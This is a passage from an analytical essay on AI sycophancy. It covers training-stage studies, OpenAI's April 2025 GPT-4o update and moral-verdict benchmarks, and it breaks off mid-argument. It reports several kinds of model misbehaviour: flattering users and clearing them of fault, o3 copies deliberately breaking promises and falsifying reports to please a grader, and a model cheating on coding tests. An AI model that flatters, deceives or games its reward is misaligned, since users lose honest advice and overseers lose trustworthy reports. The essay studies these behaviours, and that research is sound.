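The 92% figure can understate the effect of preference training. A model that ignored the user's view would score about 50% on the opinion test, so the ratio of raw scores includes agreement that would have happened anyway. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above that baseline after fine-tuning and 42.0 points above it after preference training, a ratio of 83%. More than a third of its total rise from the pretrained score came during preference training.

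The biggest late increase came from a different stage, OLMo 3's final round of training, when its opinion score rose by 11.7 points. Yang and colleagues describe this round as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which usually means that a program checks the answers. If so, a stage that didn't aim at approval made the model much more likely to take the user's side.

The pretrained scores are harder to interpret than the later ones. A pretrained model only continues text, and in the opinion test that text is a short autobiography followed by a question, so the model may just be giving the answer that the person in the autobiography would give. In the test with disputed answers, the prompt for pretrained models ended with the words "Revised Answer", which suggests that the answer should change. The evidence that sycophancy is present by the end of fine-tuning is therefore stronger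 than the evidence that pretraining alone produces it.

Yang and colleagues also tested moral verdicts, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers decide whether the poster behaved badly. Readers had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, and the researchers asked each model for a one-word verdict. After fine-tuning, SmolLM3 sided with the poster in 82% of cases, OLMo 3 in 88% and Tülu 3 in 95%. Preference training then raised OLMo 3 to 91% and Tülu 3 to 99%, but lowered SmolLM3 to 54%. The researchers counted unusable verdicts as not sycophantic, but an increase in these could explain only a small part of SmolLM3's fall. In a separate set of posts retold from the other person's point of view, the fine-tuned Tülu 3 cleared both parties 97.5% of the time.

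### What the training data contain

The same researchers tried to trace sycophancy to particular datasets. They recorded a model's internal activations when it agreed with a user and when it disagreed, and used the average difference between the two as a "direction" associated with sycophancy. Adding this direction to the activations made two of the three models noticeably more sycophantic in free conversation, while random directions of the same size had little effect. The researchers then measured how strongly each set of training data activated the direction.

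Fine-tuning data and preference data scored about the same on average. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all from fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy during fine-tuning.

However, the measure is a questionable guide to flattery in training data. One of the highest-scoring datasets consists of maths problems about people, such as a farmer named Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows to check a news report. The researchers note that high-scoring examples tend to include named individuals and cheerful words like "pleased" and "glad". The direction may reflect a friendly tone as much as a willingness to endorse false claims. Counting examples also treats each one as equally influential, but preference training works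 on the difference between two responses and could change a model more per example.

In all three families, the responses labelled as preferred activated the direction more strongly than the rejected ones. This supports the usual suspicion that preference data favors agreement, and it fits the small positive margins that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found. The title *Don't Blame The Preferences* therefore goes slightly too far, although the model has usually learned to agree before preference training begins.

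### Approval inside the fine-tuning examples

Approval could still be the source of the sycophancy in these results. Developers don't choose fine-tuning examples at random, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models wrote a sizable portion of the ones in these open recipes. Those frontier models had gone through preference training, so even before its own preference stage, a small model that imitates them could pick up habits that raters had rewarded years earlier.

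The advice test offers some support for this. In the benchmark, answers that ordinary people wrote to the same open-ended questions validated the asker's feelings 19% of the time. The pretrained models' coherent answers did so 37% to 47% of the time, and the fine-tuned models' answers did so 65% to 84% of the time. Fine-tuning thus moved the models further from how these people gave advice. One would expect this if the examples came from AI assistants with an established manner, though developers could also have asked for a warm tone on purpose.

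As a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored a separate dataset of human preferences. In all three families, it activated the sycophancy direction less than either the fine-tuning data or the preference data. This is some evidence that human choices are not the original source, but it relies on the same doubtful measure. A better test would be to fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on examples from people and another on examples from a preference-trained assistant, using the same questions for both.

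The reply also creates a problem for the recast argument. If approval includes every decision about which text to train on, it has shaped every model by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Anyone making the argument would also have to show that all those decisions were unrelated to moral truth, including the decisions of a careful author who wrote an example because it seemed right. That claim is easier to defend about a hurried rater than about everyone who contributed to the data.

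These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for larger ones. The leading companies may also optimize for approval much harder than these open recipes do, and outsiders cannot test their intermediate models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI later explained the case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which reports that the new version not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began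 restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes they probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

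Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and it generally scored well on standard evaluations. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over such concerns even when user trials look good.

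OpenAI's account is the most direct evidence that approval can make a widely used model more sycophantic, but it is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and released no version of the model trained without the new ratings. It also didn't explain what the primary reward signal consisted of. If that signal came partly from paid annotators, their approval had been limiting the effects of users' approval.

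OpenAI judged the responses by its own written standards for the model's behaviour and by how people reacted over the following days, not against an answer key. It monitored user feedback among other signals that weekend, so users' reactions helped to reveal the problem, although their ratings had probably contributed to it.

### How users' ratings differ from annotators'

Paid annotators usually rate other people's conversations, while users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down rate their own. The user may hold the false belief, have written the bad poem or be angry with the landlord that the conversation is about. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjectured that training on users' own ratings would produce more sycophancy.

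Annotators typically compare two or more responses and follow instructions about what to look for. Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single response, so a user who likes a flattering answer may never see the franker one they might have preferred. Users can also choose when to give a rating, unlike annotators, and those who give one may not be typical. They may also rate advice long before they find out whether it was any good. After the episode, OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

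Users know things about their own situation that an annotator can only guess. For example, a programmer can run the code, and a traveller can find out whether the train exists. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User ratings could therefore be more accurate than annotators' on practical questions and less accurate on questions about the user's own conduct.

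In the preference data, Chatbot Arena's users favoured validation of invalid moral and interpersonal claims by 23.4 points. HH-RLHF's crowd-workers, who were only imagining themselves in the user's position, favoured it by 3.4. Over all claims, however, the users' margin was slightly smaller than the crowd-workers'. This is roughly what one would expect if people find it harder to accept criticism of their own behaviour than correction of their facts. But no study here had users and annotators rate the same responses, so differences between the conversations could also explain the pattern.

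### Training on an automated grader

Even a well-behaved model may have learned to pursue a high score instead of what its developer wanted. As long as the scorer rewards the right behaviour, watching the model won't show which of the two it learned to pursue. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its scorer.

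Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from several points in one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, with a different set for each version. In one set, the automated grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these are reversed. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants. They never show a model acting on either, so the model can't just copy the behaviour.

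In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool it needs to complete its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often each version broke its promise.

| Point in training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
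| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's choices therefore depended far more on the grader's supposed preferences. A second test, in which the model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern, as did experiments on coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Its choices changed comparatively little when users and leadership disagreed, so the training hadn't just made it more responsive to anyone's preferences.

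Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It correctly identified the models trained to please the grader or the leadership, but often failed on one trained to please users. They also tested another organisation's model, which had learned to cheat on coding tests during training. On one question of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one.

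The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents could also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend.

The grader in this study is a program that scores code, so the results aren't about human approval. They show that reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency to do whatever earns a reward, and that this tendency can extend to keeping a promise. If the score came from a reward model trained on raters' choices, the same tendency would presumably lead a model to do whatever it believed raters liked. That would support premise 2, but it extrapolates from one kind of grader to another.

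A model can also break a promise without judging that promises don't matter. In one transcript, the late model correctly described its plan in its reasoning as "explicit deception" just before carrying it out. Similarly, in the stoplight conversation, DeepSeek described agreement as a lie in its reasoning text. Reward can therefore change what a model does or tells a user while leaving some of its moral classifications intact.

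### How much approval is to blame

In three small open models, preference training hardly changed the average level of sycophancy, yet OpenAI believes that a change in its reward signals made GPT-4o conspicuously more sycophantic in a single update. The difference may be partly due to the kind of feedback, since OpenAI added users' ratings of their own conversations. The strength of optimization could matter just as much.

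When exactly one of two responses in Chatbot Arena agreed inappropriately, voters chose that response about 55% of the time. In the earlier worked example, a preference of that size hardly mattered under mild optimization but more than doubled agreement with a false claim under strong optimization. The same modest bias among raters could therefore produce both the small changes in the open models and a large change in a commercial one. A real reward model also responds to accuracy, clarity and much else, so the example shows what is possible but doesn't predict the size of the effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed the Chatbot Arena preferences but didn't train a model on them.

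The sources also differ about who is responsible. Yang and colleagues object that blaming human preferences shifts attention from developers to users, even though developers benefit when flattery keeps people engaged. OpenAI's account partly supports this objection. Users' ratings may have pushed the model toward agreement, but OpenAI decided how much weight to give them and released the update despite its testers' doubts.

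Premise 2 of the recast argument is plausible if it means that approval has contributed to sycophancy at some stage, because raters' choices lean slightly toward agreement and fine-tuning examples can pass on what earlier raters rewarded. The results from the open models count against the stronger reading, that preference training by itself makes models tend to agree. But on the weaker reading, researchers can't use a finished model's sycophancy rate to measure the gap between approval and correctness, because some of that rate may come from imitation, a developer's written guidelines or training on automatically checked tasks. Raters' choices are better evidence about approval, and in these three datasets they favoured unwarranted agreement by about two percentage points at most.

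## Moral verdicts: what can be measured without an answer key

Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted how often raters preferred unwarranted agreement, using a language model to classify which moral claims were invalid. Yang and colleagues tested models on personal disputes and relied on Reddit forum readers' judgments of who was at fault. Neither team could look up the right answers, so both sets of figures depend on moral opinion.

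### Answer keys made of opinions

In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can build a benchmark of how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark combines a set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers. Researchers who want to score ethics have mostly used moral dilemmas, such as the trolley problem. In one version, a bystander can pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a footbridge into its path. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, would recommend acting in both cases. A Kantian would at least forbid the push, because it treats a person merely as a means. Most people say they would pull the switch but not push. Philosophers use such cases to expose this disagreement, but whoever writes the answer key has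 to side with one of these views.

LaCroix and Luccioni also object that moral benchmarks assume realism without defending it. They add that even if they were wrong about the nature of ethics, the distribution of real-world situations would make a benchmark impossible. They would rather researchers talk about values and say whose they mean.

The recast argument assumes realism in its first premise, so the complaint about realism doesn't count against it. But realists are no better placed to write the answer key, because even if moral truths exist, the people who label the test cases can only write down what they believe those truths to be. A study that scores users' approval against such labels therefore compares the users' approval with the labelers'.

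Some moral judgments, though, are hardly in dispute. Almost everyone, including consequentialists and Kantians, agrees that torturing a child for fun is wrong. A test made only of such cases wouldn't have to settle any dilemma, and a model that failed it would be wrong on any view worth taking seriously. This seems the best reply to LaCroix and Luccioni, and it works for detecting gross failures. But passing it would be little evidence about a model's judgment in the contested cases people bring to a chatbot. The reply also wouldn't satisfy Street, who would expect creatures with a shared evolutionary history to share many judgments whether or not those judgments were true.

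Many published figures on moral sycophancy rely on a much weaker answer key. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, r/AmITheAsshole, all with a top comment that blamed the poster. Eight models cleared the poster in 42% of these cases on average, ranging from 18% to 65%. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable, while the top comment said that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home.

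The commenter may well be right, but GPT-4o could have cleared the poster because it is lenient about litter, no matter who asks. Selecting only posts that the forum condemned also means that every disagreement counts as sycophancy. A model that answered by tossing a coin would score 50%. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 11 models, found that the models cleared the poster in 51% of such cases, against 0% for humans, a figure guaranteed by how the posts were selected. These results show that the models often disagree with the forum, but they can't show that the verdicts depend on who is asking.

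The same study includes a test on which moral agreement is closer to universal. The researchers gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as a plan to copy a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Among replies that took an explicit stance, 47% endorsed the action. However, a typical model took an explicit stance on only about a fifth of the statements, and the conduct ranged from deception and self-harm to mere irresponsibility.

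### What a changed verdict proves

A researcher can prove that a model made a moral mistake without knowing which of its answers was wrong. The researcher asks a question with two possible verdicts, then asks it again after changing something that can't matter morally, such as the name of the person who acted. If the model condemns the act in one version and clears it in the other, one of the two verdicts is wrong.

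Suppose a researcher puts 100 questions to a model in two versions each, and the verdict changes on 40 of them. At least 40 of the 200 verdicts are then wrong, which is an average error of 20%. The other 60 questions can add to this, because a model can give the same wrong verdict twice. In general:

average error = ½ × flip rate + share of questions answered wrongly in both versions

The average error therefore lies between 20% and 80% when the flip rate is 40%, and anywhere from 0% to 100% when the flip rate is zero. A model that always found the person innocent would never flip, and neither would one that applied the same prejudice every time.

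The bound holds only if exactly one of the two verdicts is right, and the same one is right in both versions. Some moral questions may have no determinate answer. If 10 of the 40 flips were on such questions, the minimum error would fall to 15%. The model also has to give a verdict both times, since declining to judge is not the same as judging wrongly. Finally, someone has to decide that the changed feature is irrelevant. That is also a moral judgment, but it is much less disputed than the verdicts under test, since hardly anyone thinks an act becomes wrong because a different person asks about it.

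Models answer with some randomness, so a verdict can change between two runs of the same question. To show sycophancy, a study has to find that the changes favour whoever is asking.

### Disputes told from both sides

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind from posts whose writers the Reddit forum had judged not at fault. GPT-4o picked out the disputes in which the other party was clearly in the wrong and retold each one from that party's point of view, producing 1,591 pairs. The researchers then had 11 models judge each version, answering with one code if the narrator was at fault and another if not.

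On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, and 68% for Llama 3 8B. Yang and colleagues tested open models on the same pairs.

This design addresses a weakness of the crowd comparisons, where a model may disagree with Reddit simply because it has unusual moral views. A model that applied such views consistently should still side with only one party in a dispute that has a clear wrongdoer. Telling both parties that they did nothing wrong suggests that the verdict depends on who tells the story.

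If exactly one party is at fault in every dispute, a rate of 48% implies an average error of at least 24%. But sometimes neither party may be at fault. In one pair, a boyfriend asks whether he was wrong to switch off location sharing, and in the retelling his girlfriend asks whether she was wrong to want it on. A sensible person could decide that neither was wrong. GPT-4o suggested this in a free reply to the girlfriend, but the forced choice had no option for that verdict. If neither party were at fault in 20% of the pairs, the minimum error could be as low as 14%.

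That excuse is weaker for GPT-4o, which had selected these disputes because one party was clearly in the wrong. Yet it cleared both narrators in 40% of pairs, so in those pairs it changed its verdict on the wrongdoer when the wrongdoer told the story.

But the story had changed too. People leave out what embarrasses them, and two one-sided accounts can each justify the verdict they receive. Wang (2026) audited the benchmark in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* and found that the retelling had also removed important details from 52% of the posts. Keeping only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Wang also found a rate of 49% for DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3.

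The instructions for the retelling had GPT-4o replace the poster's question with "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" In most of the published examples, however, the new narrator asks about their own conduct. In any retelling that followed the instruction literally, the code for "not at fault" would again mean that the original poster was not at fault, which is consistent and not sycophantic.

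*ELEPHANT* also contains evidence that pleasing the asker only partly explains why models clear both sides. When the researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, so that nobody was asking about their own behaviour, GPT-4o's rate of clearing both sides fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 67% to 68%. Much of this behaviour may therefore come from general leniency, or from accepting a one-sided account as true.

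A low score can also be misleading. After the researchers trained Llama 3 8B to be less sycophantic in several respects at once, it cleared both parties in 0% of pairs, but it gave neither verdict code on most prompts.

### The same post with and without the user in it

A researcher can test whether a model's verdict depends on who is asking by keeping the text of a post fixed and changing only whose story it is. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, using seven models and 200 posts from the same forum. In the independent condition, they told the model to evaluate "the narrator's actions", repeated this with five wordings, and took the majority verdict. In the other condition, they gave the model the bare post as a message from a user. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each reply implied that the narrator had acted wrongly.

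In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as a bully from college, keeps quiet about it and pushes for a conviction. One model's independent evaluation was that this was highly unethical and a severe breach of duty. Its reply to the user was that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

The table gives the results for three models. The last two columns follow from the published rates and the error bound.

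| Model | Narrator judged wrong independently | Of these, criticism withheld from the user | Narrator cleared independently, then criticised as the user | Verdicts that differed, all posts | Minimum average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 27.7% | 0% | 26% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 40.6% | 3.5% | 30% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 46.3% | 4.0% | 41% | 20.5% |

Almost all of the changes in verdict favoured the user, and the same was true of the other four models. Randomness would have produced changes in both directions at more similar rates. Because the description of the act was worded identically each time, this is the clearest evidence that moral verdicts shift in favour of the person asking.

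The minimum error is less certain than the direction of the changes. GPT-4.1 counted a reply as clearing the user if it didn't imply any wrongdoing, so some of the changes come from replies that gave no verdict. Besides changing the asker, the independent prompt told the model to evaluate someone, while the post alone left it free to do something else, such as offer sympathy. A reply that doesn't criticize the user may therefore not reflect a different judgment.

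We also don't know which of the two verdicts was wrong. The independent verdict isn't necessarily better, even if it is the model's honest opinion. In their independent verdicts, Claude condemned the narrator in 94% of posts and Qwen 2.5 7B in only 58% of the same posts, so they must have disagreed on at least 36% of them. At least one model is wrong wherever they disagree, so their average error is at least 18%.

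Li and colleagues then added a line to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, about how the user had been feeling lately. Every mood they tried raised the share of criticisms that models withheld. Loneliness raised it by 12.9 percentage points on average, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increases ranged from 17 to 25 points. A user's loneliness has no bearing on whether they wronged a colleague last year, though it may be a good reason to deliver the criticism gently.

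In a test using 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, models that had disagreed with an opinion rarely switched to endorsing it when it was presented as the user's own. They tended to find some merit in it or avoid the question. When the system prompt described the user as angry, GPT-4o's rate of moving from disagreement to no stance rose by 63 points.

### When the user objects

Another way to test a verdict is to dispute it. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of these models, which can interpret images, using 1,264 pictures from the Moralise dataset and 600 from MM-MoralBench. Each model judged whether a picture showed something morally wrong. The user then disagreed without offering new evidence, and the model had to answer again.

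Averaged over the models, verdicts flipped on 23% of pictures in the first set and 33% in the second. The picture stayed the same, so each flip means at least one of the two verdicts was wrong, even if an objection is a good reason to think again. The average error across the two rounds was therefore at least 12% for the first set and 16% for the second. GPT-4o flipped on 3% and 9% of pictures, while the open model InternVL3.5-38B flipped on 66% and 61%.

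There were only two possible answers and the user had rejected the first, so every one of these flips moved the model to the user's side, but some weren't sycophantic. Qwen2-VL-2B initially called 73% of the MM-MoralBench pictures acceptable. After the user objected to every answer, it called every picture wrong. A model that followed the user would have changed all its answers. Qwen2-VL-2B changed only the 73% it had called acceptable, so the objection seems to have triggered a fixed response. Half of the pictures are labeled "wrong", so the model's second answers matched the labels 50% of the time.

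After the objection, every model's accuracy against the dataset's labels fell on Moralise, but several models' accuracy rose on MM-MoralBench. Lee similarly found that, on factual questions, yielding to doubt can correct more errors than it introduces. But the labels in these two datasets are moral opinions, so accuracy here only measures agreement with whoever labelled the pictures.

An objection that comes with an argument is harder to interpret, because the argument may be good. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, put 78 moral dilemmas to eight models, which answered on a seven-point scale from strongly preferring one option to strongly preferring the other. The dilemmas included trolley problems, punishment, privacy and everyday situations. Wang and Koch then reminded each model of its answer and gave it a persuasive argument for a position on the opposite side of the scale.

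When the proposed position was at most two points away, the models' average answer moved 30% to 50% of the distance. When it was four or more points away, the average answer moved 7% to 24%. In 157 trials at those longer distances, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the proposed position. Unlike the other models, DeepSeek-V3.2 accommodated distant views more than near ones.

A model that simply adopted its user's opinion would have closed the whole gap between them, however wide. These models closed only part of it, though the percentages overstate their resistance. Half of a two-point gap is one point on the scale, and 24% of a four-point gap is also about one point, so the more accommodating models could have moved about as far in either case. The flip test doesn't apply to these movements, because a persuasive argument is a feature that can matter morally, and we want a model to change its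 view when it hears a good reason.

Wang and Koch also looked for the pattern in factual questions. They found no clear effect of distance and concluded that the pattern is specific to moral judgment. That conclusion needs more support, because the check covered only 17 questions and four models and could easily have missed a real effect. They had also kept only questions on which the model already leaned at least 70% toward the correct side. The moral dilemmas had no such filter, so the difference could come from the models' confidence rather than the subject.

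### When only the wording changes

Moral verdicts also change for reasons unrelated to pleasing a particular person. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with human participants on moral dilemmas. People often judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly than the participants and usually endorsed doing nothing.

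That could be a moral position, since some philosophers defend a difference between doing harm and allowing it. A second bias is much harder to defend. Most of the models, unlike the participants, tended to answer "no", whatever "no" meant in the question. If one person asks whether to report a colleague's mistake and another asks whether to keep quiet about it, a model that says "no" to both has told the first to keep quiet and the second to report it. If one course is right and the other wrong, one of them has received bad advice. This is the purest form of the flip test, because the act and the facts are the same in both versions.

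A robustness check in *Beyond Sycophancy* gave a similar result. The researchers reworded a fifth of their dilemmas in two ways without changing the content. Depending on the model, the most likely answer stayed the same across all three wordings in only 50% to 75% of cases. Many of the changes were probably small on the seven-point scale, because the models still ranked the dilemmas in nearly the same order.

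Wang and Koch also attributed the same opinion to different sources. Models were generally more influenced by an opinion when the prompt presented it as their own earlier judgment. Neither this tendency nor the lean toward "no" favours the user, but both can produce errors, so a high flip rate on moral questions isn't by itself a measure of sycophancy.

### What users reward

Approval is a plausible cause of verdicts that favor whoever is asking only if people like being told that they are in the right. The Stanford researchers who reported the 51% figure tested this in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which the Reddit forum had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. The researchers did not tell them the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people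 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

Cheng and colleagues found that participants who read the supportive replies rated themselves more "in the right" than those who read the critical ones, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. These judgments did not differ significantly by whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply.

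Participants also rated the quality of supportive replies 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use the supportive model again, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covers the live conversations and one of the other experiments. Their confidence in that model's morality and integrity was 6% higher in the imagined disputes and 9% higher in the live conversations. They described the supportive and critical models as objective or fair about equally often.

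The live experiment provides evidence about how approval relates to moral truth, even though nobody knows who was right in those 800 conflicts. The researchers assigned the chatbot's stance at random, so it had no connection with who had behaved well. Participants still approved more of the chatbot when it sided with them, and that part of their approval can't have been a response to the moral facts. If both parties to a quarrel consulted the same chatbot, each would tend to reward a verdict that cleared them. If only one of them was at fault, the verdict clearing that person would be false.

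We can't determine from the random assignment how much of the remaining approval depended on the facts. That would have required knowing whether people who were in the right valued support more than people who were in the wrong.

The size of the preference is also uncertain because the experiment had no neutral chatbot. The critical one was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Participants who rated it lower may have disliked criticism, or they may have noticed that it condemned them regardless of what they said. A balanced chatbot might have been rated closer to the other chatbot, or even above it. The ratings of imagined disputes are more informative on this point because the critical replies in them followed a human commenter's arguments.

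Data from preference training suggest a small effect in the same direction. *ELEPHANT* examined pairs of answers to 1,445 requests for advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers validated the asker's feelings 38% of the time, and the rejected ones 33%. Preferred answers were also slightly more likely to avoid direct guidance, but no more likely to accept the asker's assumptions. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on their participants' ratings, so their experiments measure the incentive but not its effect on a model's verdicts.

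## Whether the measured gap shows no relation or a partial one

In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the side the chatbot took was random, so part of the participants' approval had nothing to do with who was right. Premise 3 of the recast argument is the much larger claim that approval as a whole is unrelated to moral truth. Researchers can test the corresponding claim about factual questions, because they know the answers.

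### Two senses of "no relation"

Approval and truth could be statistically unrelated, meaning that raters approve of right and wrong answers equally often. They could also be unrelated in an explanatory sense, meaning that the truth of an answer doesn't help explain why raters approved of it.

Street's claim is explanatory. The wind and tides are unrelated to the sailor's destination, even if the boat happens to reach Bermuda, because nothing about Bermuda affects them. Selection favoured many of the evaluative judgments that people think are true, an overlap that Street says "begs for an explanation". A realist can't answer her just by pointing to the overlap, because that is what she wants explained.

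A strong correlation across many separate questions is still evidence of a connection. Someone who guesses on 100 yes-or-no questions has about a 3% chance of getting at least 60 right. On 1,000 questions, the chance of getting at least 600 right is less than one in a billion. If raters did that well on 1,000 unrelated questions, luck would be a poor explanation.

Some correlations are accidental, though. In the flawed question-answering experiment, the starting model chose answer B 88.5% of the time. If B were correct on 60% of a test's questions, such a model would score about 58% without reading them. Shuffling the options would remove this advantage.

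In other cases, a third factor links approval to truth. Suppose a model writes long answers mostly when it knows the subject, so that 80% of its right answers are long but only 40% of its wrong ones are. A rater who approves of every long answer and no short ones will approve of right answers twice as often as wrong ones, without checking any of them. This correlation has a cause, but it depends on how the model writes. If training makes every answer long, the rater will approve of all of them, whether they are right or wrong.

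In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, the philosopher Knut Olav Skarsaune defends a third-factor explanation against Street. He assumes that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad. Ancestors who enjoyed nourishing food or their children's welfare pursued these things more vigorously and left more offspring. People also tend to value what they enjoy. Selection therefore led people to value things that, on his assumption, are good for them, although none of their ancestors had to detect goodness. Skarsaune calls this a "pre-established harmony" account to distinguish it from tracking.

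Approval can also depend on correctness without correlating with it. In the earlier example with three slopes, raters always gave credit for correctness, yet in one case their approval carried no information about it because appealing answers were so often wrong. Sharma and colleagues found a milder version of this. The reward model behind Claude 2 nearly always scored a polished falsehood above a one-line correction, but it usually scored a correction with an explanation above the falsehood. Someone who saw only the first comparison might conclude that the reward model gave truth no weight or penalized it.

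An experimenter can separate these possibilities by changing only whether an answer is true, for example by altering one digit in a calculation, and seeing whether approval falls. Observing which answers raters like is weaker evidence, even with statistical controls for style.

Raters who test programs can respond to real errors and still approve many faulty programs. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A faulty program can fail one of these tests and be rejected, so approval partly tracks correctness, but the tests catch some errors much better than others. A program that gives the wrong output for half of all inputs has a 25% chance of passing two random tests, while one that is wrong for 5% of inputs has about a 90% chance.

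### What the factual findings show

The table sorts the main factual findings by how approval, or a reward model's score, was related to correctness.

| Study | Relation | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, programs | Positive | Raters accepted working programs more often than faulty ones, though by a smaller margin after training |
| Wen and colleagues, questions about a passage | Nearly absent or inverse after training | Hurried raters accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones in one setup, and probably more often in the other |
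| Sharma and colleagues, crowd-workers | Positive | They usually chose an explained correction over a polished falsehood |
| Sharma and colleagues, reward model | Inverse | A polished falsehood nearly always beat a one-line correction |
| Shapira and colleagues, users' false beliefs | Positive on most prompts, inverse on a large minority | Corrections had the higher average score more often than agreement did |
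| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, factual claims | Positive | Raters favoured agreement more when the user's claim was valid than when it was contested |
| Chandna and colleagues, repaired training | Positive | Accuracy rose along with reward |
| Yano and colleagues, maths and programming | Positive on average, sometimes inverse at the top | Right answers usually scored higher, but wrong ones could take the very highest scores |

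Most of these findings show that approval favours correct answers, but not reliably. The exceptions have recognisable causes, such as a story the model had little access to, a correction only one sentence long, or a user who had already stated a false belief.

The table isn't a representative sample. Researchers who study sycophancy look for situations likely to produce it, so they probably find inverse relations more often than they occur in ordinary use. On the other hand, a study needs an answer key, and questions with clear answers may also be the ones raters find easiest to judge.

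Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters in HH-RLHF favoured the more agreeable response by 14.5 percentage points when a factual claim was valid and by 9.8 when it was contested. The margins were 14.2 and 7.8 in Chatbot Arena, and 4.1 and 1.1 in Community Alignment. Raters who simply liked agreement would also favour agreement with valid claims, but the smaller margins for contested claims suggest that raters in all three datasets responded to the quality of the claim as well as to agreement. A contested claim isn't necessarily false, however, and the responses to the two kinds of claim may have differed in other ways.

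The repaired training experiment comes closer to testing an explanation because it changed how much of the evidence the models could see. Most of the gain in accuracy depended on access to the story, which contained the facts that made an answer right. Because the researchers changed what both models saw, we can't tell how much each change contributed to the improvement. The experiment also used no human raters.

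On factual questions, the evidence does not show that approval and truth are unrelated in either sense, because partial correlations between them are common. For programs, we can also see how truth affects a rater's verdict.

### The argument from optimization strength

A defender of premise 3 can accept all this and still object that it describes the wrong responses. Correlations among ordinary answers show how well approval tracks correctness before anyone optimizes for approval. Training then selects for answers that win approval, and those may be the answers for which approval is least reliable. A rater's two quick tests are a useful check on a program whose author wasn't trying to pass them, but they are less useful when training has rewarded a model for passing simple tests.

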